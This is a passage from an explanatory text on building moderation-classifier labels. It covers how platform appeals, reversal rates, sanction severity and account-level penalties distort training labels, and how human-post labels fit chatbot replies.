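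### Why a platform restores a post

Meta restores posts that it removed by mistake, but also "when circumstances change", and sometimes without an appeal. The right change to the label depends on the reason:

| Reason for the reversal | Example | What to do with the removal label |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer made a mistake | The reviewer took a quotation for the author's own view | Change it to 0 |
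| New context arrived | Ben explained that Ana is a friend | Change it to 0 and store the explanation with the text |
| An exception applied | A minister's insult breaks the rule, but voters should know about it | Keep the 1 for breaking the rule and record the exception separately |
| The rule changed | The platform now allows the insult | Keep the 1 under the old rule and use 0 under the new one |
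| The platform let the matter go | It restored the post without looking at it again | Review the post properly or leave it out |

A classifier that sees only the text can at best learn what share of comments like Ben's are jokes. Appeals give a poor estimate of that share, because many people who make such jokes won't bother to appeal.

A rule change also affects posts whose authors did not appeal. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content when it also contained signs of a threat. If an appeal now restores an older post without such signs, the engineer should relabel all similar posts under the new rule.

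Some reversals are partial. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook had removed. The centre, an independent body that settles disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, found that the photo followed Meta's rules because the photographer had blurred the nipples. It recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did. Labelling the photo 0, for non-violating, would leave out the age restriction.

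The centre can also rule for the user by default if a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions were defaults. The centre didn't judge the content in these cases, so they are no reason to change a label.

To apply the table, an engineer needs to know why each post was restored. Public reports don't help much. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) sorts appeals by the rule behind the original removal, not by the reason for the reversal. The reviewer who decides the appeal could record that reason with one extra click.

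### Who appeals

The author of a removed post usually knows about the removal and has something to gain from an appeal. Someone who objects to a post that stayed up must report it, learn that the platform kept it, and then ask for another review.

On Facebook in the EU, people who had reported posts filed 1.94 million complaints in the first half of 2025 because the posts stayed up, while authors filed 2.25 million about removals. About 10% of the reporters' complaints led to a removal, and 35% of the authors' complaints led to a restoration. Other services get hardly any complaints from reporters. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers Tumblr, counts nine valid ones in the second half of 2025, of which one succeeded. These complaints can't reveal mistakes about posts that nobody reported.

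Authors also have reasons not to appeal. Some won't care about one lost comment, and others may doubt that anyone will listen. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals tools. If Ben couldn't mention his friendship with Ana, the second reviewer would see the same threat as the first and would probably uphold the removal.

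But people who did break the rules can appeal too, since appealing is easy. Maynard reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025. It is therefore plausible but not certain that appealed removals are wrong more often than other removals.

### From 3% to 93%

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts. Users appeal 1,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 300 because the posts didn't break the rules. If every appeal ruling is right, an engineer training a classifier on these decisions knows that 300 removals were wrong and 700 were correct, but doesn't know whether the other 9,000 were correct.

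Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 moderation decisions are appealed and 300 of those are reversed. The overall error rate is 3% (300 out of 10,000) if all 9,000 unappealed decisions were correct, and 93% (9,300 out of 10,000) if they were all wrong. The appeals data alone can't narrow this range, and the 30% reversal rate among appeals is only one possible value within it.

To get a single figure, the engineer has to assume something about the unappealed removals. Let *a* be the share of removals that authors appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. Let *k* be how often unappealed removals are wrong, relative to appealed ones. Then

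error rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*kr*

Here *a* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.3, and the answer depends almost entirely on *k*:

| Unappealed removals are wrong | Error rate | Wrong labels left after correcting the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 0 |
| A fifth as often as appealed ones | 8.4% | 540 |
| Half as often | 16.5% | 1,350 |
| Equally often | 30% | 2,700 |
| Always | 93% | 9,000 |

In the middle row, the data start with 1,650 wrong labels, and correcting the successful appeals fixes only 18% of them.

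Facebook's EU figures are close to this example. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and comments, received 2.25 million complaints about removals, and restored 786,000 items after complaints. The error rate could be anywhere from 3.3% to 93.8%, depending on how many unappealed removals were wrong. If they were wrong half as often as appealed ones, it would be 19%. These rates are approximate because some complaints and restorations concern removals from earlier periods.

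The calculation also assumes that appeal reviewers are always right. If 70 of the 700 failed appeals should have succeeded, the lowest possible error rate rises to 3.7%. If the platform restored 100 of the 300 posts as a favour, it falls to 2%.

### Reversal rates in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users had appealed since the law took effect. Maynard collected the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, which cover complaints about accounts as well as content:

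| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 40% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 12% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it covers only the decisions that people contested. YouTube's reversal rate could be lower than TikTok's because YouTube makes fewer mistakes, receives more meritless appeals, or has appeal reviewers who are harder to persuade.

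The reversal rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated as a share of all removals or only of complaints. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million. That is under 5% of removals, but in the EU, TikTok reversed its decision in almost half of complaints.

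Facebook's EU report for the first half of 2025 allows a comparison between rules:

| Rule | Removals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
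| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |

Facebook restored 2.5% of its removals for cybersecurity and the same share for hateful conduct, but almost all the cybersecurity appeals succeeded and most of the hateful-conduct appeals failed. Appeal results alone would therefore make the cybersecurity removals look much less accurate. People who post malicious links probably don't appeal, so most cybersecurity appeals come from users whose harmless links Facebook blocked. People who post insults about immigrants may appeal because they object to the rule.

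Appeals don't consistently succeed more often when software made the original removal. Software made 94% of the nudity removals but only 15% of the bullying removals, which might suggest that reviewers correct software more often than they correct colleagues, but it also made over 99% of the spam removals, and only 27% of those appeals succeeded. Bullying appeals may also fail because the second reviewer knows no more about the people involved than the first did.

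Meta also publishes the share of automated removals on Facebook that it later reversed in each EU language. It ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The software may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may appeal more. An engineer would have to check samples in both languages to find out.

Very few disputes go to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 that reached a decision, but this probably includes default rulings. With its default rulings included, Appeals Centre Europe found against platforms in 88% of its cases. Where it saw the content, the figure was 59%:

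| Type of dispute, April 2025 to March 2026 | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content, all rules | Almost 600 | 52% |
| Removed as restricted goods | 100 | 65% |
| Removed as nudity or sexual activity | 229 | 48% |
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Content left up, all rules | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Left up after a hate-speech report | 1,433 | 70% |
| Left up after a misinformation report | 310 | 31% |
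| Left up after a restricted-goods report | 19 | 0% |
| Suspended accounts | Under 150 | 35% |

The centre disagreed with platforms about restricted goods only when platforms had removed something, which suggests that they enforce this rule too strictly, although there were only 19 cases. For hate speech, it disagreed more often when platforms had left something up. But three civil-society groups supplied over 1,000 of the cases about content left up. These groups can recognise hate speech in Slovak or Polish and went looking for it, so the 70% disagreement rate isn't an estimate of how often platforms misjudge reports of hate speech in general.

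The centre's decisions aren't binding, and it knows of only a few of these groups' cases in which a platform complied. So the platform's log may still record a post as acceptable after a successful appeal. Whether that label is wrong depends on whose reading of the rule the engineer trusts, the centre's or the platform's.

### The Colombian police cartoon

A single mistake can also produce many wrong labels. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

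According to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's final decisions, a Meta reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of material from criminal organisations. A bank stores a "hash" of each image, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and software checks new or existing posts for matches. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, the software found and removed it. Three people had viewed it, and nobody had reported it.

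Meta says that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank. If Meta followed this procedure, both reviewers were wrong. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, but under its rule against inciting violence instead.

The software had removed other copies too. The users who posted them filed 215 appeals, and 210 (98%) succeeded. The successes triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the image was still in the bank. Meta took it out only after the board chose the case. It then restored the remaining copies and cancelled the related penalties. It didn't allow the board to publish the total number of removals.

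Suppose the cartoon had been removed 2,000 times and an engineer corrected only the labels for the 210 successful appeals. The training data would then contain 210 copies labelled 0 and 1,790 labelled 1. A classifier trained on them would learn to score the cartoon at about 0.9, even though reviewers had nearly always cleared it on appeal. The original mistake would also affect new drawings of police violence, because a classifier, unlike a bank, scores images it has never seen.

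Because everyone posted the same picture, the 210 successes in 215 appeals are very good evidence about the removals nobody appealed. Appeals are normally a poor guide to those removals because the posts differ. A few people might have added a caption that did break a rule, but the engineer could reasonably change all 2,000 labels to 0 and check the exceptions. Storing which bank entry caused each removal would be even better, because one correction could then be applied to every label that came from that entry.

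Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes a similar remedy for the banks. Some teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops enforcement against a group of matching items after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed. Reviewers then check the items and can move harmless ones to an "ignore" bank that protects them from removal. Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker. It refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would mislead people because later steps can correct a bank's mistakes, though in this case the correction took a month and required the board to intervene.

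A circuit breaker still depends on appeals. If the software had removed only three copies of the cartoon and the users who posted them had not appealed, the cartoon would have stayed in the bank.

### Labels that change after training

A successful appeal may come after the classifier has already been trained on the wrong label. Across Facebook and Instagram in the EU, Meta's median time to decide a complaint is 0.9 hours, but the person who posted the content may take weeks to file one. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content removed in the previous six months and takes 65 days on average, so a final ruling can come more than eight months after the removal. Correcting the label in the log then has no effect on the classifier until the next training run.

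The engineer could hold back recent removals from the training data until most appeals are over. Meta similarly waits a month after the end of the reporting period before it calculates how many automated decisions it has overturned, and notes that a small portion of reversals may come later.

Waiting for appeals delays training on new kinds of abuse, and it soon yields few further corrections. In the example with 300 reversals, suppose 240 arrive within a week and the other 60 later. Waiting several months instead of a week would correct those 60 labels but leave the 1,350 mistakes that nobody appealed. A sensible compromise is to train on week-old labels and rebuild the training set from the current log before each training run, so that it includes later corrections.

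### Reviewing removals nobody appealed

As with never-reviewed posts, reviewing a random sample of the 9,000 unappealed removals would give an estimate of how many were mistakes. If reviewers check 400 and find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate for this group is 15%, with a 95% range of about 11.5% to 18.5%. Adding the 300 known mistakes puts the overall error rate between about 13% and 20%, which narrows the range from 90 percentage points to about six.

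Meta already takes samples of this kind, though from all its enforcement actions, not just the unappealed ones. Meta's *Precision* explains that people relabel each sampled item, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. Facebook's precision in mid-2026 was about 91% worldwide, which implies that roughly 9% of actions were wrong.

Combining this with the EU appeals figures gives a rough estimate of *k*. If 9% of Facebook's 23.8 million EU removals were wrong, that is about 2.1 million mistakes. Appeals corrected 786,000, which leaves almost 1.4 million among the 21.5 million removals that nobody appealed, an error rate of 6.3%. The error rate for appealed removals was 35%, so *k* would be about 0.18, much lower than the 0.5 in the worked example. Even so, appeals would have missed 63% of the mistakes. The two sources cover different places and dates, so the exact figures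 are unreliable.

A sample measures the error rate but corrects only the mistakes it includes, here 60 out of 1,350. Sampling each rule separately is more useful. Suppose 1,000 of the unappealed removals were for nudity and 600 of those were wrong. Rechecking all 1,000 would fix 44% of the remaining mistakes with 11% of the work of rechecking everything. For the other rules, the engineer could use soft labels based on the sampled error rates.

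Auditors who check the sample shouldn't see the original decision, because they may defer to it. They also lack the author's explanation of the post, which an appeal can provide. A platform could reduce this problem by inviting people whose posts are sampled to explain them before the auditors decide. Some wouldn't reply, but the platform would hear from people who would never have appealed.

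## Reducing many kinds of sanction to a yes-or-no label

An audit can establish that a post broke a rule, but the engineer still has to decide how to label the sanction that followed. When Facebook restored the Czech photographer's nude for adults only, it chose an option between removing the photo and leaving it alone, and a binary label has no separate value for that option. The engineer therefore has to choose a cutoff for severity and label every sanction above it as 1.

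### From a warning screen to a ban

A platform can cover a post with a warning screen, hide it from minors, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning advertising money or remove it. It can also give the author a strike, which is a mark on the account's record that leads to heavier penalties later, a suspension, which may last a few days, or a permanent ban. In *Content Moderation Remedies*, Goldman (2021) describes dozens of measures that internet services have imposed and argues that the debate about moderation concentrates too much on whether to remove content. He thinks a wider choice would make moderation more effective and better protect free expression. His argument is about how services should treat their users, so it doesn't follow that a classifier needs dozens of labels.

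The EU's public database of moderation decisions sorts sanctions into four fields:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Removed, access disabled, demoted, age-restricted, interaction restricted, labelled, other |
| Payments | Suspended, terminated, other |
| Service | Partly or wholly suspended, partly or wholly terminated |
| Account | Suspended, terminated |

A platform must fill in at least one field and may fill in all four. In the European Commission's sample record, a platform disables access to a video, ends payments, and suspends both the service and the account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the format has a start date and an end date for each kind of restriction, so a record can show whether a suspension lasted three days or three months. But there is no value for a strike or a warning to the user. A case that ends in only a warning may therefore be missing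 from the public database, although the platform's own log would include it.

In August 2026, the European Commission ranked disabled access as the most common restriction, followed by removal and "other restriction", but its overview gave no count for each. The ranking probably reflects online shopping more than social media. Maynard reports in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping files most of the records, nearly all of them about product listings.

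Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, gives counts by restriction for one type of content, which platforms had marked as "synthetic media". They cover 153 million records from September 2023 to April 2026, about 98% of them from Facebook and Instagram:

| Restriction | Records | Share of all synthetic-media records |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 129.8 million | 85% |
| Demoted | 19.1 million | 12% |
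| Labelled | 1.4 million | 0.9% |
| Other visibility restriction | 1.2 million | 0.8% |

If only removed posts were classed as unacceptable, the demoted and labelled posts, which account for more than 20 million records, would become examples of acceptable content. Sekwenz cautions that the figures count records rather than separate posts, and that a platform may have restricted a post for reasons unrelated to AI.

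Platforms also differ in which sanctions they report. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Account restrictions made up 57% of Facebook's records, 1% of TikTok's and none of YouTube's. If an engineer counted only account restrictions as violations, more than half of Facebook's records would be positive and almost none of TikTok's, but this difference wouldn't show that Facebook's users wrote worse posts.

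None of the eight platforms reported any restrictions on payments, although YouTube has long cut off advertising income as a sanction. Each record also listed only one kind of restriction. Platforms now occasionally combine different kinds. Sekwenz counts about 838,000 synthetic-media records that list restrictions on visibility, service and account together.

The database is incomplete in other ways too. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared it with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, against 150,000 in the database. An outsider therefore can't use the database to estimate how often a platform chooses each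 sanction.

### The same insult with two labels

Suppose a platform warns users for a first violation and suspends them for seven days after a third. Lena, who has a clean record, tells someone, "You're too stupid to own a keyboard." Omar, who has two previous violations, writes the same sentence to someone else. Reviewers find that both comments break the rule against insults, so Lena gets a warning and Omar gets a suspension.

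If the engineer counts suspensions and bans as 1, Lena's comment gets a 0 and Omar's gets a 1. Both reviewers applied the platform's rules correctly. But a classifier that sees only the text can't tell the comments apart. At best, it can predict the share of people writing this sentence who have enough strikes for a suspension.

That share can rank insults in the wrong order. Take two insults that always break the rule, a mild one popular with long-standing troublemakers and a harsh one popular with new users:

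| Insult | Authors with at least two strikes | Correct score for breaking the rule | Score if only suspensions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Harsh | 20% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the mild insult but not the harsh one. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the harsh insult also flags the mild one. A developer who read the scores as measures of severity would conclude that the mild insult was three times as bad as the harsh one.

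A mistaken strike can also make a later label wrong. If reviewers wrongly gave Omar a strike for a joke last month, that strike helped make today's sanction for the insult a suspension instead of a warning. Correcting the joke's label after an appeal wouldn't change the insult's label unless the engineer also recalculated the sanction for the insult.

The labels can change even when users' behaviour doesn't. If a platform introduces a strike system and gives everyone a clean record, it will issue mostly warnings at first. As strikes build up, the same insults will lead to suspensions more often. An engineer who used suspensions as labels would see an apparent rise in serious violations, caused only by users' longer records.

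### What else affects the sanction

The type of account and the product limit which sanctions are available. A platform can stop advertising payments only to someone who receives them, so a popular video maker might lose her income for a remark that could not bring the same penalty for a casual commenter. Local law can also affect the sanction, as with the gambling posts that Meta blocked in Indonesia. Convenience may matter too, since some of the Indian moderators were more likely to remove a post when reducing its visibility took more steps.

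Some sanctions aren't punishments, since a platform may label a post to inform readers. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI to make a deepfake generally have to disclose that it is artificial, and Sekwenz describes labelling as an alternative to banning synthetic media. A label on an AI-generated picture of the Pope on a skateboard might mean only that the picture isn't a photograph.

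Platforms can also label harmless posts by mistake or because of their subject. Sekwenz cites a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the manually reviewed videos had a warning but contained benign information. Another 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information but had no warning. An engineer who counted every warning as a violation would train a classifier to treat a good deal of sound medical advice as unacceptable.

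A lighter sanction can therefore mean a less serious violation, a first offence, a different country or no violation at all. If the log contains only the sanction, the engineer can't tell which of these applied.

### When the platform punishes an account

Suspensions and bans also cause problems because they apply to a person, who may have written hundreds of posts. Suppose a platform bans someone who wrote 400 comments, 12 of which broke its rules. If the engineer labels all 400 as violating, 388 of the labels, or 97%, are wrong. Similarly, most of the comments that Wulczyn and colleagues sampled from around the time Wikipedia users were blocked weren't attacks.

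In their 2023 study, Trujillo and colleagues distinguish the cause of a moderation decision from its target. The cause is whatever broke the rule, and the target is whatever the platform restricted. Only the cause can justify a label on a text:

| Cause | Target | Text to label as violating |
|---|---|---|
| One post | The same post | That post |
| One very serious post | The post and its author's account | That post, but not the author's others |
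| Several violations over a year | The account | Each post that a reviewer found to break a rule |
| A profile that impersonates a company | The account | Possibly none |

The public database doesn't clearly separate the content that led to a sanction from the post or account that was sanctioned. Its content types include text, images and video but not accounts, so platforms often enter "other" for an account and add a note. The field for the content's date can hold either the date of a post or the date the account was opened. Matching a suspension to a post by date could therefore select something the user wrote on the day they joined instead of the post that led to the suspension.

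This affects much of the data. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that more than 75% of Meta's 237 million records concerned accounts, and repeated the earlier recommendation to record cause and target separately. Even outside reviewers with a formal role often can't see the cause. Appeals Centre Europe reports that in the vast majority of its disputes about suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not supply the content behind the decision.

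An engineer inside the platform can get better labels by using the reviewers' findings about individual posts and ignoring what happened to the account. If the log links a ban to the 12 comments that led to it, those comments are labeled 1. The other 388 should keep whatever label they had before the ban, even if nobody reviewed them.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a platform has sanctioned 1,000 posts. It labelled or demoted 500, removed 350, removed another 120 and suspended their authors, and removed the last 30 and banned their authors. The engineer can draw the line in four places:

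| Sanctions that count as 1 | Posts labelled 1 | Share labelled 1 | Accuracy of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Removal or heavier | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| Suspension or ban | 150 | 15% | 85% |
| Ban only | 30 | 3% | 97% |

With the first cut-off, the engineer has no negative examples and has to find them elsewhere. A model trained only on these 1,000 posts could reach almost zero loss by giving everything a score of 1. With the last cut-off, the model has 30 positive examples, and its negative examples include 470 posts that the platform removed. If the platform was right to remove them, the classifier learns to treat hundreds of violations as acceptable.

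A higher cut-off also leaves the classifier less to learn from the text. A removed post may well differ from a labelled one in its wording, but if suspensions differ from removals mostly because of the user's record, a text classifier trained to separate them mostly learns noise, or which subjects repeat offenders tend to write about.

The cut-off also changes the meaning of a score threshold. A model that learned only the overall share of positives would give every post a score of 0.5 with the second cut-off, 0.15 with the third and 0.03 with the fourth. A developer who flagged everything above 0.1 would flag every post with the second and third cut-offs and none with the fourth. The model's average cross-entropy loss would be about 0.69, 0.42 and 0.13, so it would seem to improve as the cut-off rose, even though it still couldn't tell one post from another.

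The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse depending on which sanctions count as "yes". Suppose two classifiers each flag 200 of the 1,000 posts. The first flags 20 labelled or demoted posts, 100 plain removals, 60 removals with suspensions and 20 removals with bans. The second flags 10, 170, 18 and 2 posts in the same categories.

| Sanctions that count as 1 | First classifier: precision | First classifier: recall | Second classifier: precision | Second classifier: recall |
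|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Removal or heavier | 90% | 36% | 95% | 38% |
| Suspension or ban | 40% | 53% | 10% | 13% |
| Ban only | 10% | 67% | 1% | 7% |

The second classifier is slightly better at finding removals, but the first is far better at finding suspensions and bans. Each developer could accurately report only the row that favours their own system, so a buyer would need to know the cut-off to interpret either claim.

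Published figures for real systems are hard to compare for the same reason. EU rules require the largest platforms to report how well their automated moderation works. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall, and TikTok reported 98% and 94%. These figures don't show that TikTok's software is better unless both companies counted the same kinds of violation and action. Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms interpreted the same reporting duties differently.

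YouTube's figures for user content are 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall. If both are right, about 1% of the test items were positive, and the software missed nearly all of them.

### Ordinal models

An ordinal model keeps the order of the sanctions instead of cutting it in two. The engineer might number them from 0 for no sanction to 4 for a ban. One common version gives each post a single score *s* and learns a cut-point θ for each step up the scale. The chance that a post gets sanction *k* or a heavier one is

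Pr(sanction ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θₖ − *s*))

For the 1,000 sanctioned posts, the cut-points could be set at 0 for removal, 1.73 for suspension and 3.48 for a ban. A post with a score of 0 would then have a 50% chance of removal or worse, a 15% chance of at least a suspension and a 3% chance of a ban, matching the overall shares. For a post with a score of 1, these chances would be 73%, 32% and 8%.

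The model learns how wording affects *s* from all 1,000 posts, so it doesn't have to learn about bans from only 30 examples. The engineer can also choose the cut-off after training instead of building four classifiers.

The model assumes that the sanctions have one order and that the same features of a text raise the chance of a more severe sanction at every step. Neither is certain. It isn't obvious whether an age limit is more severe than the loss of advertising income. If a platform removes mostly insults but bans mostly spammers, no single score can describe both decisions well.

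An ordinal model trained on sanctions also learns users' records, as a binary one does, so it would put Lena's comment on a lower step than Omar's. The engineer can reduce this problem by giving the model the author's number of strikes during training and setting that number to zero when scoring. The model then estimates the sanction a first offender would receive for the text. This is much closer to a measure of severity, since a platform that suspends someone for a first offence probably considers the post serious. The method works only if the training data include enough first offenders and the log records the strikes that counted on the day of the decision.

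### One output for each sanction

Alternatively, a classifier can have separate outputs for an age limit, a demotion, a removal and a suspension. This design doesn't require the sanctions to be ranked, and it suits a platform that wants to predict which one a reviewer will choose. The photographer's nude would get a 1 for the age limit and a 0 for removal.

However, each output needs enough examples, and the ban output still has only 30. Missing entries also become false labels. In the 2023 records, platforms never listed more than one kind of sanction. If a platform removed a video and also stopped payments for it, the record might contain only the removal, and the payments output would then be trained on a wrong 0.

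Perspective offered separate scores for threats, insults, identity attacks, profanity and "severe toxicity", but Hartmann and colleagues report that later research generally kept only the toxicity score and reduced it to yes or no. They object that Jigsaw gave each score a one-sentence definition and didn't explain how the scores related to toxicity or to one another. A developer who saw a high score for severe toxicity had little basis for deciding what to do differently.

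### Separate labels for the rule and the severity

A reviewer can also record which rule a post broke and how serious the violation was, without considering who wrote it. The platform then uses the author's history to choose a sanction and stores that choice in a separate field. The reviewer would label Lena's and Omar's comments as insults of the same severity.

| Labelling method | Lena's comment | Omar's comment |
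|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, any sanction counts | 1 | 1 |
| Yes or no, suspension or ban counts | 0 | 1 |
| Order of sanctions | Low | High |
| One output for each sanction | Warning | Suspension |
| Rule and severity | Insult, minor | Insult, minor |

Ye and colleagues' results on Reddit suggest that a model can learn separate reasons for removal more easily than a single label that combines them. Meta already keeps a separate severity number for each type of violation.

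But reviewers may not record the rule consistently, and the categories may overlap. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) examines the 17 categories in the EU's database. One is a catch-all for any other breach of a platform's terms. Its subcategories include nudity and forbidden goods, although prohibited products have their own category. Every breach of a more specific rule is also a breach of the platform's terms, so a platform can often choose between two correct categories, with no instruction about which to prefer. The catch-all was the most common category in August 2026. Ranucci and colleagues recommend more compulsory fields for the kind of rule the platform enforced.

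Reviewers also need clear instructions for rating severity. If the form offers only "minor, moderate or serious", one reviewer may judge the words and another the likely harm. A few example posts for each level would help, as would hiding the author's strikes until the reviewer has answered.

### Scales built from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two comments is worse than to give either a mark out of ten. In best–worst scaling, a rater sees four comments and picks the most and the least offensive. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle pair unknown. The simplest score for a comment is

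score = (times chosen as most offensive − times chosen as least offensive) / times shown

If a comment appears in eight sets and raters pick it as the most offensive in five and the least offensive in one, it scores 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Showing 10,000 comments eight times each would take 20,000 sets. Showing each comment to ten raters separately, as in the Wikipedia research, would take 100,000 ratings, although each rating is quicker than judging a set.

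Comparing comments avoids the problem that one person's "very offensive" is another's "slightly offensive". But a comment's score depends on the other comments in the sets. A mild insult will score high among birthday greetings and low among death threats. The scale also doesn't mark where violations start, so someone still has to read comments along it and decide.

Another method keeps ordinary ratings but estimates how strict each rater is. In a simple version, the log-odds that a rater calls a comment hateful equal the comment's severity minus the rater's tolerance. If a comment has a severity of 1, a rater with a tolerance of 0 has a 73% chance of calling it hateful, and a rater with a tolerance of 2 has a 27% chance. With enough overlapping ratings, the model can estimate both severity and tolerance, so a comment doesn't get a high score just because it went to strict raters. This assumes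 that raters differ only in strictness, so the model doesn't fit well when a rater is relaxed about swearing but sensitive to sexism.

An enforcement log alone can't provide either kind of scale, because each reviewer normally judges one post at a time and few posts have several reviewers. But a platform could have raters compare a few thousand posts from the log, then check whether the severity its reviewers recorded ranks those posts in the same order.

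### Why a binary label may still be enough

Binary labels are easy to collect and check. Precision, recall and AUC all have simple definitions for them, and a new reviewer has to learn to answer only one question. A severity scale with poor instructions could easily add more noise than information.

People may also agree more on a decision than on its details. When 24sata's moderators rechecked disputed comments they had blocked, they upheld the block in 51% of cases, but upheld both the block and the rule originally cited for it in only 18%. These cases were unusually difficult, but they show how much agreement can fall when a label includes more detail.

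The final choice is often binary as well. A filter either sends a chatbot's reply or holds it back, and a document either goes into a corpus or stays out. Training on finer labels can still help with such choices, as soft labels did for Wulczyn and colleagues.

The engineer can keep all these advantages without basing the label on the sanction. The label can instead record whether the text broke a particular rule, so Lena and Omar both get a 1 regardless of the suspension. Where severity matters, the engineer can record it alongside the label. A developer who later wants to block only serious insults can then change the threshold without having every post reviewed again, which would be necessary if the log recorded only "suspended or not".

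## Whether labels from human posts fit text written by an AI

A classifier trained on comments like Lena's and Omar's learns from what people write to each other on a platform. A developer who uses it to check a chatbot's replies applies it to text with a different kind of author, reader and purpose.

### A comment and a reply

| | Ben's comment | A chatbot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A person with an account | A model answering a user |
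| Audience | Ana and anyone else who can see the thread | Usually only the user who asked |
| History | Ben's earlier posts and sanctions | The earlier conversation |
| What prompted it | Ana's post about her ride | A request, perhaps to translate or invent something |
| Typical harm | It frightens or humiliates someone | The user believes it and acts on it |

The small audience makes mistakes harder to notice. Platforms learn about many violations from bystanders, but no bystander sees a private reply. Meta's ranking formula multiplies severity by predicted views, so a reply with one reader would usually rank low, even if the chatbot had given the same bad advice to thousands of people in separate conversations.

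Users also copy AI replies into posts. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that platforms should apply the same rules to harmful content whether or not AI produced it. It also discusses Fisher, who rejects the idea that text a user generates through a language model is the user's own speech. Whoever is right, a platform can consider the post, the account and the audience, while a filter that checks the reply before the user sees it can use only the conversation.

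The request often decides whether the reply is acceptable. Suppose a chatbot's reply is "Next week I'm pushing you in the canal."

| The user's request | Should the filter block the reply? |
|---|---|
| "What do you think of my ride time?" | Yes |
| "Write a text that will scare my ex away from the club." | Yes |
| "Translate this comment for me." | No |
| "Write the villain's next line in my cycling comedy." | No |

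If these four requests are equally common, the best score for a classifier that sees only the reply is 0.5. More labels wouldn't improve it, because the missing information is in the request.

### Which rules carry over

| Does the rule carry over? | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, mostly | Threats against the user, sexual content involving minors, slurs aimed at a person | Hardly any request would justify the reply |
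| Only with the request | Insults, violent language, hateful statements | The user may want a translation, a quotation or a villain's dialogue |
| No | Spam networks, fake accounts | The violation lies in how accounts behave |

In their labelling rules for OpenAI, Markov and colleagues count "I will kill you" as violence but accept that it may be fine in fiction. They also allow hateful statements quoted for commentary, and sexual content in medical or educational material.

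Some sentences are acceptable in a person's post but not in a chatbot's reply. A nurse could truthfully post "I'm a nurse, and I'd take the higher dose," and a moderator would have no reason to remove it. If a chatbot writes the same sentence, the claim to be a nurse is false.

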